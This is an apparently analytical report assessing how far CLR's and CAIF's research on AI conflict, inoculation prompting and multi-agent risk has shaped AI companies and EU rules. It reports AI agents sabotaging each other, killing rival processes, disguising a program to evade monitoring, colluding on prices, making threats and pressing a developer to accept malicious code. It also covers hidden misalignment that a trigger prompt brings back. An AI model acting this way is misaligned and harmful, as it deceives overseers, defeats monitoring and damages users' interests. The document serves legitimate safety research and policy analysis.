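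It is still a poor example of counterfactual impact. Without CLR, Anthropic would almost certainly have had the technique by October 2025, because people working with Anthropic had written it up. CLR separately showed that one general sentence works against emergent misalignment, extended the method to backdoors and tested an explanation of why it works. The teams may also have exchanged ideas in either direction before they published, but we can't tell from the papers.

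### CLR finds a flaw

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026), CLR's Riché and Warncke then examined how much of the effect was real. Both had worked on the paper by Tan and colleagues, and they suspected a simpler explanation for some of its results, which they call conditionalization. If every training example begins with the same sentence, whatever it says, a model may learn to show *all* of its new habits only when it sees that sentence. Once the sentence is gone, the bad habit fades and the technique looks successful, but the good habit fades too.

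To separate the two effects, they repeated seven setups from the two papers. In some runs they replaced the inoculation prompt with an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. In others they used many different rewordings of the inoculation prompt, often thousands, so that the model couldn't latch on to one form of words. Five of the setups gave usable comparisons of all three:

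| What the examples taught | Fixed inoculation prompt | Many rewordings | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| French (wanted), playfulness (unwanted) | Suppressed both | Brought back most of the French and a little playfulness | Suppressed some habits partly or fully |
| Spanish and capitals (each unwanted in turn) | Suppressed both | Brought back both | Suppressed neither |
| Bad medical advice | Suppressed the advice and the general misalignment | Brought back most of the advice, and reduced misalignment only slightly | One sentence reduced misalignment |
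| Insecure code | One prompt of two reduced misalignment | Removed the benefit | One sentence reduced misalignment |
| Reward hacking | Both prompts reduced misalignment | Removed most of the benefit | Much the same as for insecure code |

In the last two setups, even changing an ordinary system prompt between training and testing reduced misalignment. Riché and Warncke concluded that, in at least some cases, part of the apparent benefit came from the mismatch between training and testing, but they couldn't say how much. Their experiments were limited by using models weaker than GPT-4.1 and only one training run per data point.

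The earlier placebo experiment suggests that the mismatch doesn't explain the whole effect. If any fixed sentence worked, the placebo should have reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1, and it didn't. But given the results in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, the original figures aren't a reliable measure of the true effect, especially for smaller models.

Later work exposed a related weakness. The bad behaviour often remains in the model and can come back. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculated models gave misaligned answers to general questions 6% of the time, against 11% for models without inoculation. The researchers also used training data that could make a model identify itself as Hitler. Models trained on it with a second inoculation prompt, about answering personal questions as a well-known twentieth-century person might have, never did so in ordinary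 use, but did so in 90% of answers when the researchers put the prompt back.

An invented word does not solve this either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied the bad behaviour to a made-up term that no user would type by accident. Prompts that merely mentioned a "quarantine" still raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51 on questions like those in training, and from 0.17 to 0.37 on other questions. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests that the leaks are hard to predict from the wording because a prompt tends to bring the behaviour back when it puts the model in an internal state like the one it was in during training, even if the words differ. That result is a correlation from one family of models and two behaviours.

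CLR has worked on a replacement for the prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which CLR lists among its publications for the year, uses a small add-on to the model that carries the unwanted trait during training. The researchers remove the add-on afterwards. One reason to replace the prompt is that it often fails to provoke the unwanted trait, perhaps because the original model refuses harmful requests.

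If Anthropic does use inoculation prompting, CLR's criticism may be more useful to it than the original paper. Anthropic already had the technique, but Riché and Warncke's post gave a reason to distrust some of the evidence for it. We found no sign that Anthropic changed its training because of the post.

### Does work on personas count?

None of this research is about bargaining or threats, and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) knew that when it chose the work. CLR's *2025 Plans* said that most of its research effort would go to an "externally legible" subject that could lead to collaboration with AI companies, and that it wanted a reputation as a leader in one area by the end of the year. The three candidates were how models develop personas, meaning broad and stable characters; how models behave in long interactions with each other, including negotiations, which CLR had "long focused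 on" as a source of s-risk; and the use of AI for strategy research.

CLR chose personas. This was probably a good decision by the goal it had set, since other researchers now test, criticise and extend work that CLR led. But CLR's best-documented influence is therefore on a subject it picked partly because outsiders would understand it, and not on the option closest to AI conflict, which it turned down.

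CLR's staff think a malicious persona is among the worst ways for alignment to fail, because a system that wants others to suffer could cause far more suffering than an indifferent one. Clifton argued in 2023 that developers might be able to shape an AI's dispositions "in coarse-grained ways" even if they did not fully align it. Spite is the obvious example of such a disposition. An agent that values its opponent's losses may turn down a deal that benefits both sides, or carry out a threat when it has nothing left to gain.

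The research on spite that CAIF and the Foresight Institute funded tries to make this connection directly. CLR's staff investigated whether training models on zero-sum games makes them spiteful in other settings, but had not published the results by the end of 2025. If such training does make models spiteful, and something like inoculation can prevent it, companies that train agents to compete would have a practical reason to use CLR's work, and using it would reduce AI conflict in the ordinary sense. In 2026 the staff decided to narrow their research on personas to malevolent ones.

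The personas work is good evidence that CLR can do research that AI companies notice, but so far it is only indirect evidence that work on reducing AI conflict has made a difference. It would be stronger evidence if companies listened to CLR's proposals on SPIs because of the reputation CLR has earned.

### Claude against Claude

The closest thing to a company study of AI conflict is Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), published on 13 August. The researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and told each to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. The program ran on a fourth machine that all of them could use. The copies started with no information about each other. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

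All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes. One copy of Claude Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust program report itself as the TypeScript version so that the rival's monitoring software would leave it alone. Sometimes one agent ended the fight by locking the others out, and sometimes all but one gave up.

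With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Greater skill didn't simply make the models more peaceful, since some truces came only after one agent had won by force and then reversed its victory.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled their dispute with a tournament that the fastest version of the program would win. The Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers accepted the result. This resembles proposals for two sides to replace a war with a less destructive contest. The tournament was not a safe Pareto improvement, because an agent that would have won the fight could lose the tournament, leaving its user worse off. The agents that conceded also abandoned what their users had asked for.

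The researchers also found collusion when three to eight agents sold the same product with identical costs and instructions to maximise profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even with no way to talk, agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

These experiments resemble a test of CAIF's 2025 catalogue, which divides failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The catalogue's ideas could have reached Anthropic's researchers through colleagues, since Anthropic staff helped write it and Dario Amodei, the company's head, was a CAIF trustee in 2024. But the researchers grouped their results differently, under conformity, failures of knowledge and incompatible goals, and discussed price-fixing under conformity. They said that behaviour they had seen in real use inspired the turf-war experiment. Their web article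 does not name any work by CLR or CAIF, although it may link to some.

At a workshop in February, before Anthropic's study, outside participants advised the Center on Long-Term Risk that somebody should test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. Self-replicating malware used against a colleague fits that description, but anyone starting to study conflict between agents would look for obvious bad behaviour first. The similarity is not evidence of influence without a named person or document connecting the workshop to the study.

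### Commerce and accidents

Commercial pressure is a simpler explanation for why companies study conflict between agents. According to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), the leading laboratories and start-ups were pushing tools in April that let agents use email and message boards and interact with people and other AI agents. A company whose customers run many agents at once will see those agents conflict, and it has a business reason to find out why. In its study, Anthropic also examined whether teams of agents find more software vulnerabilities than agents working alone, which interests the company whether or not it cares about conflict.

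The incidents of the past year are another possible cause, and Anderson describes three of them. OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were taking part. Copies of Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories while one pressed a volunteer developer to accept malicious code. A hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate copies of Claude.

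But in all three incidents the agents cooperated too well rather than fighting each other. OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from other agents played an important part in its incident. A company that learned only from these events would mainly try to stop agents from following each other, which could make conflict worse. Anderson points out that pressure to resist exploitation by other agents may make an agent more attached to its own goal and less willing to accept correction. The threats in Vending Bench Arena show that this worry is realistic.

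Anderson argues that developers have to balance three failures at once, and that making agents harder to exploit can make them more likely to fight. CAIF's catalogue drew the same distinction a year and a half earlier. Companies may need that distinction to see that fixing one kind of misbehaviour can cause another, though they did not need it to see that their agents misbehave in groups. Conflict researchers therefore have something useful to tell companies, if companies will listen.

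### DeepMind's ten million dollars

The joint funding call of June 2026 is the best documented case of an AI company working with the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF). CAIF, Google DeepMind and their partners named three recent papers as their inspiration, one each from DeepMind, ARIA and CAIF, and listed thirteen earlier works on which these build. One of the thirteen is Clifton's 2020 agenda, so the call credits CLR's research. Another is a 2023 paper by Conitzer and Oesterheld, apparently not their paper on SPIs, which lists Oesterheld first.

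CAIF was one of the organisations that issued the call, its research director is the first author of one of the three papers, and Clifton is one of its trustees. So the credit may have come from CAIF and not from DeepMind. Google DeepMind's own announcement, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), is a better guide to what the company thinks. It refers to the company's 2025 framework for understanding interactions between agents and its recent work on traps that agents meet online. It lists CAIF as a partner but mentions none of CAIF's research.

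Their reason was that millions of agents from different organisations will soon negotiate and trade with each other, while most safety tests still examine one model at a time. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven reported a similar explanation from Rohin Shah, who directs the company's research on AGI safety and alignment. Shah linked the programme to the mass-market arrival of agents that work without human oversight and take instructions from other agents. Commercial deployment can explain the call. The attack on Hugging Face can't have prompted it, because the attack happened a month later, in July.

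Shah is the researcher who argued with Kovařík about bandits and caravans, so at least one senior person at DeepMind has thought hard about SPIs. Neither the announcement nor the text of the call mentions SPIs or surrogate goals, and the omission is not due to ignorance.

The programme does allow research on conflict. In a version that the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners circulated to universities, one of four research areas covers the basic tools that trust between agents depends on, including identity, reputation and commitment. Commitment races and SPIs both depend on what agents can commit to, so a proposal to study surrogate goals would fit there, but so would a proposal for a better way to check an agent's identity when it makes a payment.

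Influence is harder to trace here than at Anthropic, because DeepMind researchers helped to found cooperative AI. If the 2020 agenda led DeepMind to take an interest in groups of agents, its own staff were partly responsible for that agenda. CAIF's additional contribution would be keeping the subject going outside the company and helping to bring DeepMind together with other funders. Under their selection criteria, the funders consider whether a market failure makes it unlikely that commercial interests will solve the problem, which is a version of the counterfactual question.

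Universities and nonprofits must lead the funded projects, and companies can join only as partners. The call therefore changes what DeepMind pays others to study, but not what it trains or tests itself. DeepMind may end up using some of the test environments that the grants produce.

### What CLR has asked companies to do

CLR has also planned to approach developers directly. In 2020 it suggested that developers could coordinate on certain features of their systems, which was a first step towards asking them to. For a while, one of its main plans for preventing AI conflict was to write an "overseer's manual", a guide for the people in charge of advanced AI systems.

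At the end of 2023, Clifton explained that an AI system could settle early on a way of bargaining that later proves catastrophic, and that its overseers might not notice or know what to do. The manual would give them basic advice on how to implement SPIs and when to leave difficult decisions about bargaining to wiser successors. Clifton thought that CLR was ready to write the manual, planned to draft it over the following few months and wanted comments from outside researchers. The aim for the first half of 2024 was to bring CLR closer to "shovel-ready interventions".

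In 2025, CLR reported something more modest. It had summarized its internal work on the manual, including a post on ways we might want AI systems to be wiser, for its collaborators on bargaining between agents that cannot affect one another. Those collaborators may well improve the advice, but they do not oversee a company's models. No published manual for overseers has turned up.

The requests about SPIs have followed a similar path. Staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) planned to consult contacts at AI companies about their drafts, and to hire someone whose work would include working with community members who have connections at the companies. After the February workshop, they returned to research. By the summer of 2026, CLR could report its short evaluation of models' commitments, some explanatory writing on the game theory, and an unfinished benchmark of how well AI models understand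 SPIs.

The benchmark could matter more than its place in the list suggests, because AI systems will need to understand SPIs if they are going to help with research on bargaining or decide for themselves whether to use them. Oesterheld and colleagues suspected that language models did not understand SPIs. A company could run the benchmark cheaply and report the score in a system card, which would be a small but visible form of adoption.

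CLR has few people to do this work. Its staff ran a four-week online course on SPIs in August, partly to find researchers to hire. Of the eight people on its 2026 summer fellowship, six were studying personas, one was studying s-risk strategy, and one was working on SPIs with Nathaniel Sauerberg as an outside mentor. CLR may have sent drafts to companies privately, but it has not published a finished request that a company could accept or refuse.

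## Has any law, code or official report changed because of it?

Governments can turn some of a charity's advice into obligations for companies that could otherwise ignore it. They also tend to publish drafts and the names of contributors, so influence on them should be easier to trace. The best candidate for such influence is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that AI companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CAIF's trustees claim that later drafts incorporated a majority of CAIF's additions on multi-agent risks, and comparing the drafts can test part of that claim.

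### How "conflict" got into the Code

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and left the details to the Code. Independent experts wrote the Code in four working groups. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), they based their first draft, of 14 November 2024, on a public consultation that had closed in September with 427 submissions. They then collected 354 survey responses to that draft and published a second on 19 December. The final version came out on 10 July 2025.

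All three versions contain a list of possible sources of "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The entries on interacting AI systems changed as follows:

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | "Colluding" with other AI systems "to do so" | "Colluding" with other AI systems | As in December |
| Conflict | No entry | "Mis-coordination or conflict" with other AI systems | As in December |
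| Interaction in general | Access to tools, "including other models" | The same, plus a separate entry for interactions with other AI systems | As in December |

In November the drafters seem to have been worried specifically that AI systems might help each other escape human control. The words "to do so" in that draft's entry on collusion look like a slip, but they seem to refer to the entry just before, on models that seek power and resist changes to their goals. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's draft AI Code*, a law firm's summary, reproduces the words without comment. In December the drafters dropped the phrase, so that collusion of any kind counted, and added conflict.

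They did not explain why. In the notes to their *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) described their main changes to this part of the Code, such as setting out how they had chosen the risks, but did not mention conflict. They also warned that wording based on feedback might not appear in the final Code. Comments on the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) were open until 30 March 2025, and the conflict entry was still in the Code in July.

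### Was it CAIF?

The vocabulary is the best reason to think so. From December, the drafters used all three headings of the Cooperative AI Foundation's catalogue (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) in two neighbouring entries. The foundation published the catalogue on 19 February 2025, two months after the December draft, so the drafters can't have taken the scheme from the published report. Somebody who already knew it probably passed it on. A respondent with a general worry about AI agents would more likely have written about errors spreading from one agent to another, which is how other officials have described the problem.

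The timing also fits. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) wrote when it launched its Impact Report that in 2024 it had "engaged productively with the multi-stakeholder consultation" and had argued for including multi-agent risks. Strictly, that term refers to the consultation that closed in September. If CAIF asked for an entry on conflict then, the drafters left it out of the November draft and changed their minds in December. CAIF's comments on the November draft seem more likely to have made the difference, which fits the trustees' reference to "later drafts".

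But no one who received CAIF's comments has credited it. The drafters thanked respondents in general, and any other respondent could have asked for the same entry. No other request for it has turned up, but that is only weak evidence of CAIF's influence, since most respondents have no reason to publicise what they asked for. The trustees' word "majority" can't be checked from the drafts either, because they don't show how many additions CAIF proposed, including any that the drafters rejected.

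The drafters could also have got the same ideas from Anka Reuel, a vice-chair of the working group on governance, who co-wrote the catalogue. Her group probably didn't write the list of risk sources, which was closer to the remit of the group on risk assessment, but the drafters say the four groups worked closely together. If Reuel suggested the entry, CAIF's research would still deserve some of the credit, but its policy work might deserve none.

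More likely than not, CAIF or someone who had worked on its catalogue got the word "conflict" into the Code, and it would not be there otherwise. It is less clear whether CAIF affected the entry on collusion. The drafters had thought of collusion by November, and their wording suggests they came to it through worries about losing control of AI. CAIF could remove most of the doubt by publishing the comments it sent, with their dates.

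### What a company has to do about it

The entry for "mis-coordination or conflict" has a modest effect. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign it to look for systemic risks in several steps. A company first lists risks that its model could pose to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It then considers what could cause each risk, and the entry is one of ten model tendencies listed for this step. Finally, it decides which of the risks are systemic. For each systemic risk, it has to write scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

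Suppose a company expects its customers' purchasing agents to deal with rival firms' agents, and that some of these agents may threaten each other. The company should consider this because conflict is on the list of risks to consider, but it can stop there if it concludes that the damage would be too small or too local. To count as systemic, a risk must come specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the businesses that use them. An advertising war between two shops would not qualify, but a conflict between trading agents that froze a payment system might.

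Companies have to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For these, the Code (Samwald and colleagues) also requires companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. For any other risk, a company may use a different kind of criterion if such levels are unsuitable. The Code therefore treats conflict between AI systems as a possible source of risk but sets no specific threshold for it.

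The Code also contains one safeguard aimed at groups of agents. Samwald and colleagues give eight examples of safety measures, and one is "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways of identifying models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. A company can choose other measures from the list, or something not on it. These techniques would help to establish which agent did what, which might deter some threats, but they don't cover how an agent should respond to a threat.

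The Code appears to contain nothing about threats between AI systems, binding commitments or bargaining. Its rule on coercion applies to people. Outside evaluators lose protection from legal retaliation if they use their findings to threaten a company. So the Code reflects CAIF's general message that interacting AI systems can fail in their own ways, but not CLR's proposals for making those failures less harmful. Still, CLR staff who want a company to test how its model handles threats can now point to a commitment the company has signed, provided they have a test to offer.

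There is little public evidence that the entry has changed what companies test. Thirteen months after the final Code, Anderson at CAIF still found almost no tests of several agents together in companies' system cards. Companies may have assessed conflict without telling the public, because they send their risk reports under the Code to the EU's AI Office, which has to respect commercial confidentiality. The AI Office could publish how many of those reports discuss conflict without naming any company.

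### Praise from the people who asked for it

CAIF's staff have described the Code more generously. In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, an article for TechPolicy.Press, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) called it a promising start and wrote that "for the first time" a governance framework had acknowledged the risks inherent in interactions between agents. Natàlia Fernández Ashman was CAIF's communications officer and Marta Bieńkiewicz its policy and partnerships manager. Their biographies below the article disclose this, but the article itself doesn't mention that CAIF had argued for such wording. Their praise shows that CAIF was pleased with the result, but it isn't an independent assessment.

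Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz also made the Code sound stronger than it is. They wrote that it clarifies the duty of "providers of AI systems" to mitigate multi-agent risks throughout a system's life. But the safety chapter applies only to companies that provide the most capable general-purpose *models*, not to firms that build products on top of them, and those companies have to mitigate a multi-agent risk only if they judge it to be systemic. They did call the Code "only a piece of a larger puzzle", and most of their article is about what is still missing. They compared AI agents to ships, which broadcast their identity and course, and asked for registries, unique identifiers and central incident reporting.

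Maartje Nugteren, in a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, cites the Code to show that regulators are "not starting from zero" on multi-agent risk. This is some evidence that people outside CAIF find the wording useful, although Mila is Yoshua Bengio's institute and Bengio chaired one of the Code's working groups. The brief describes the Code as listing "collusion and miscoordination" as tendencies that require evaluation. The Code lists them only as something to consider, and it also lists conflict, the part of the entry that matters most for threats. Nugteren probably meant nothing by the omission, but even a reader looking for material on interacting agents can easily miss a single word in an appendix.

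### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, to give them a shared account of what scientists know about advanced AI. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February. It has eight sections on particular risks, from cyberattacks to effects on the labour market. None is specifically about interacting AI systems, and the closest are those on reliability and loss of control.

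The subject does come up. Nugteren summarises the findings as showing that systems of several agents fail in new ways, and that errors can spread and grow as the agents interact. These failures are accidents, and the usual remedy is better checking. An agent that passes on a wrong figure is not in conflict with the agent that receives it. Better checking would not solve the problem of an agent deliberately carrying out a threat.

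CAIF's catalogue also covers errors that spread through networks of agents, so Bengio and colleagues could have drawn on it for this finding. Several people connected with the catalogue contributed to the report. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a co-author of the catalogue, was on the writing team of more than thirty. Vincent Conitzer, who helped develop safe Pareto improvements, was one of 24 senior advisers. Allan Dafoe and Lewis Hammond were among about seventy informal reviewers, as were three more of the catalogue's authors, Alan Chan, Adam Gleave and Chandler Smith.

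This suggests that the writers knew CAIF's work, but it also makes it hard to treat any mention of that work as independent recognition. A citation would add little, since one of the writers would be citing a work she co-wrote. The advisers also included people who had studied interacting agents long before CAIF existed, such as Nick Jennings and Gopal Ramchurn, who were publishing on negotiation and trust between software agents about two decades ago. Either could have contributed a sentence about the failures of multi-agent systems, as could the reviewers from AI companies that were already selling agents.

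If CAIF's ideas reached the report, their effect was small. People connected to CAIF were well placed to argue for a section on conflict, but the report has none. They may not have asked for one. The writers had also narrowed this edition, after consultation, to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, which left less room for new sections.

The Code and the report are not two separate successes, because several people worked on both. Bengio chaired the report and one of the Code's working groups. Marietje Schaake, who chaired another working group, was a senior adviser to the report. Two of the Code's vice-chairs also worked on the report, Daniel Privitera as a special adviser and Rishi Bommasani as a member of the writing team. An idea that persuaded a few of these people could appear in both documents without having spread very far. The overlap also makes official documents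 on AI easier to influence, because there are not many people to persuade.

### Singapore, a British funder and the standards to come

Singapore has published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. According to Nugteren, officials there note that interacting agents can create risks for a whole system, because one agent's mistake can quickly spread to others. This passage, too, is about accidents, and nothing known connects it to CAIF or CLR. Officials can see for themselves that errors spread when businesses link AI agents together. The framework is a useful comparison for the EU Code because it suggests what officials write about multi-agent risk when CAIF has no known part in the drafting.

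The British research agency ARIA has gone further than either, by putting its name to the joint funding call of June 2026. The call includes a research area on commitment, which is closer to bargaining than anything in the EU Code. But CAIF helped to issue the call, and one of the papers behind it was ARIA's own, so ARIA was probably already interested in groups of agents.

ARIA's own choices would be better evidence than a text it shares with CAIF. If ARIA later funds work on threats or failed bargaining in a programme without CAIF, and its staff explain where the idea came from, that would be fairly strong evidence of influence on a public body. If no project on conflict wins funding in the current call, the mention of commitment was probably mostly about payments and identity checks.

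Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz also reported in 2025 that AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, were starting to develop ways to evaluate interactions between agents. They didn't attribute this to CAIF, and the institutes have their own reason to do it, since they test the models that companies are turning into agents.

CAIF does not seem to regard the matter as settled. On 2 September 2026 it published a memo whose title, "Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance", implies that governments still lack both. The next decision in Europe will come sooner than any revision of the Act. The Code's drafters described it as a possible bridge until the EU adopts formal technical standards, which a joint committee of the European standards bodies is writing. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz expect those standards to replace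 the Code by 2027. The committee could require a test for "mis-coordination or conflict", with a method and a threshold, which would be a much bigger change than the Code made. If it leaves the phrase out, CAIF's probable contribution to European rules will have lasted about two years.

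## Would advanced AI systems avoid conflict without this work?

An entry in a European code or a test in a company's system card makes no difference if the AI systems were never going to fight. Any system powerful enough to start a catastrophic conflict might also be clever enough to see that it would be wasteful and find a way to avoid it. In that case, research on bargaining would add nothing, however widely people adopted it, because the systems would work out the answers themselves.

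### The case for leaving it to the machines

There are good reasons to think advanced AI systems would avoid conflict without this work. If a fight is wasteful, both sides have a motive to look for a deal that avoids it. More capable agents should find such deals more easily, and AI systems may have means that states lack, such as letting each other inspect their code or handing a negotiation to a successor that cannot break its word.

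People have sometimes avoided conflict with much less capability than advanced AI systems would have. In its April 2026 agenda for research on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) mentions two historical precedents: single combat between champions and "counting coup", in which warriors of the North American Plains won honour by touching an enemy. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Yudkowsky arrived at something like surrogate goals independently of Oesterheld. An AI system that could do years of research in a week would probably find such methods too.

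CLR's researchers accept much of this. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni expects that "smart agents will likely avoid catastrophic conflict overall", and objects only that the usual arguments for this are weak and overconfident. In its 2026 agenda, CLR also concedes that AI systems will probably use SPIs by default.

The disagreement is therefore about the remaining risk and whether anybody can reduce it now. CLR doesn't put a number on "likely". If AI systems have a 70% chance of avoiding catastrophe unaided, research could reduce a 30% risk, but if they have a 99% chance, the remaining risk is only 1%.

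### What it takes to avoid a fight

In their 2022 essays for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni considered whether AGIs would avoid conflict without help. Two AGIs might fight because at least one of them doesn't regard the fight as a loss, so no deal would suit both. Or both might regard it as a loss but lack the abilities to avoid it. If neither ever happens, AGIs will avoid wasteful conflict on their own.

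The abilities AI systems need to avoid conflict depend on its cause, and one cause is private information. Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. A knows it would win with probability 0.8, so it expects 70 from war and won't settle for less. B thinks the odds are even, so it expects 40 from war and won't let A have more than 60. No division satisfies both. If B knew the true odds, it would expect only 10 from war, and both would accept any split that gave A between 70 and 90. A can't convince B just by saying it is strong, because a weak A would say the same. It needs a way to prove its strength, preferably without revealing its plans.

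Commitment problems can cause a war even when both sides have full information. Suppose A and B have even odds of winning today, but A is growing stronger and will have an 80% chance next year. B can expect 40 if it fights now. If it waits, it will get at most 30, because A will be able to insist on at least 70. A would promise to let B keep 45 permanently, but B has no reason to trust that promise once A is stronger. Leaving aside what B earns in the meantime, it does better to attack now. An AI system that could bind its future self would remove the problem by making the promise credible.

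Very capable agents may well be able to disclose and commit in these ways, but Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni name two obstacles. First, fundamental limits on computation could make it infeasible for even a very capable agent to prove how an enormous program will behave. Second, if several AI systems are gaining power quickly at the same time, each may think it too risky to adopt technology that would help them cooperate. For example, a system that opens itself to inspection might show its rivals where to attack.

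Even if AI systems could disclose information and make commitments perfectly, two other causes of conflict would remain. One is miscoordination, where each agent bargains sensibly given what it expects but their demands are incompatible. The other is a preference for conflict itself, such as spite.

### Commitment races

The ability to make binding promises can even bring about miscoordination, through the commitment races that Clifton described in 2020. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. To put numbers on it, let the resource be worth 100, and let each system demand either 40 or 60. If both demand 40, they share what is left over equally. If both demand 60, they fight and destroy everything. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

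| | B locks in 40 | B locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A locks in 40 | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A locks in 60 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

If B can see that A has already locked in 60, B does best to take 40. Going first is an advantage, as in Chicken, so each system has a reason to commit before it finishes checking whether the other has committed. If checking takes time, both may lock in 60 before either finds out. A system that has to guess should lock in 60 if it is more than 80% sure that the other will settle for 40. (At exactly 80%, demanding 60 averages 60 × 0.8 = 48, and demanding 40 averages 50 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.2 = 48.) If both systems are that confident, both will lock in 60 and get nothing, even though each calculated correctly.

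The two systems might avoid conflict if each demanded 60 unless it learned that the other had made an incompatible commitment. But each has a reason to leave out this escape clause, because a system known to back down encourages its rival to demand more.

People who expect smart agents to avoid conflict often have in mind a policy that Yudkowsky proposed. Suppose A thinks that 50 is a fair share and B demands 60. A accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so B can expect slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50. If B demands 80, A accepts with a probability just under 5/8. Nobody who knows about this policy can expect to gain by demanding more than 50, and if somebody does, A still usually avoids a fight.

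DiGiovanni answers that B might not have known about A's policy. If B locked in its demand of 60 because it expected A to give way, the policy comes too late to deter it, and there is about a one in six chance that they destroy the resource. The two may also disagree about what is fair, with much the same result.

Another hope is that AI systems will follow logical decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were also deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. Such an agent won't grab 60, because a rival that reasons the same way would grab 60 too. This works for identical agents, but DiGiovanni sees no reason to think that two rival systems would be so closely linked that if one grabbed 60, the other would too. Even copies of the same Claude model sabotaged each other in Anthropic's turf-war experiment, though they don't reason carefully about decision theory.

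More intelligent agents don't clearly win commitment races, because careful thought takes time. If an agent commits early and refuses to think about its rivals, a more intelligent rival will yield. This avoids conflict but rewards the agent that refused to think. The critics are probably right that mature systems would seldom end up in conflict, since any agent that notices a rival's commitment in time would rather yield. Their argument is much weaker for systems that can already make binding commitments but haven't yet thought hard about when to make them.

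### Would an aligned system ask first?

An AI system that tries to do what its overseers want should check with them before it does anything as drastic as starting a war. If it always does, ordinary alignment research may be enough to prevent conflict. In essays for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni describe several ways consultation could fail. Developers might already have locked in a design that can't solve information and commitment problems. AI systems might have distorted the overseers' preferences without anybody intending it. A catastrophe might also have left the overseers unable to answer, so that the system acts on a mistaken idea of what they wanted.

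Each of these is possible, but only if something else goes wrong first, and people already have other reasons to prevent most of those earlier failures. These possibilities alone don't make a strong case for research on conflict in particular.

A better objection is that people should wait until they have aligned AI assistants, which could do in weeks the bargaining research that now takes years. The three researchers accept much of this. They would put off questions that assistants could answer later and think more about how to use the assistants. They still favour some work now, because AI systems might make bad commitments before anybody has asked the assistants for advice, or might become misaligned before they can do useful research.

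Research on SPIs is also hard to delegate to AI systems. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about checking AI systems' experimental work, because people have a good record of judging ordinary science. Conceptual work is harder to check, since people mostly have to read the argument and think about it. Most of the open questions about SPIs are conceptual, and CLR's staff have found current models mostly poor at them, even when given plenty of background material. However, CLR isn't very worried that a scheming AI would sabotage this research. SPIs should make every party better off, so even a misaligned system has no clear reason to interfere.

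Clifton's idea that developers could shape even a misaligned system in coarse ways goes back to the 2022 essays, which give a reason to think it could work. If developers train two systems side by side and keep whichever scores higher, each gains when the other does badly, so training may favour systems that want to harm their rivals. Developers can foresee this danger without knowing what else the systems will come to want. Similarly, somebody watching human evolution might have predicted that people would sometimes want to hurt each other, without predicting what else they would care about. Developers could stop rewarding systems for beating each other, but they would have to do it early, before a system learns to behave well in training only because it knows it is in training.

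Spite is the best answer to the claim that clever systems will avoid conflict without help, because a spiteful agent may not want a peaceful deal. It is less convincing as a reason to need specialists in AI conflict, since a company would want to get rid of a spiteful model anyway, if only because customers would complain.

### When agents would adopt SPIs by themselves

The theoretical case that AI systems will use SPIs without help comes largely from CLR. It rests on programs DiGiovanni and colleagues designed, which renegotiate when bargaining fails if the other program is also willing.

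In an example from CLR's agenda, A and B are negotiating over the values of a powerful successor. A insists on a 50% share. B insists on 80%, and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation, both keep their full demands and the talks still fail, but each has agreed to fall back on an ordinary struggle for control, with no doomsday devices, provided that the other agrees too.

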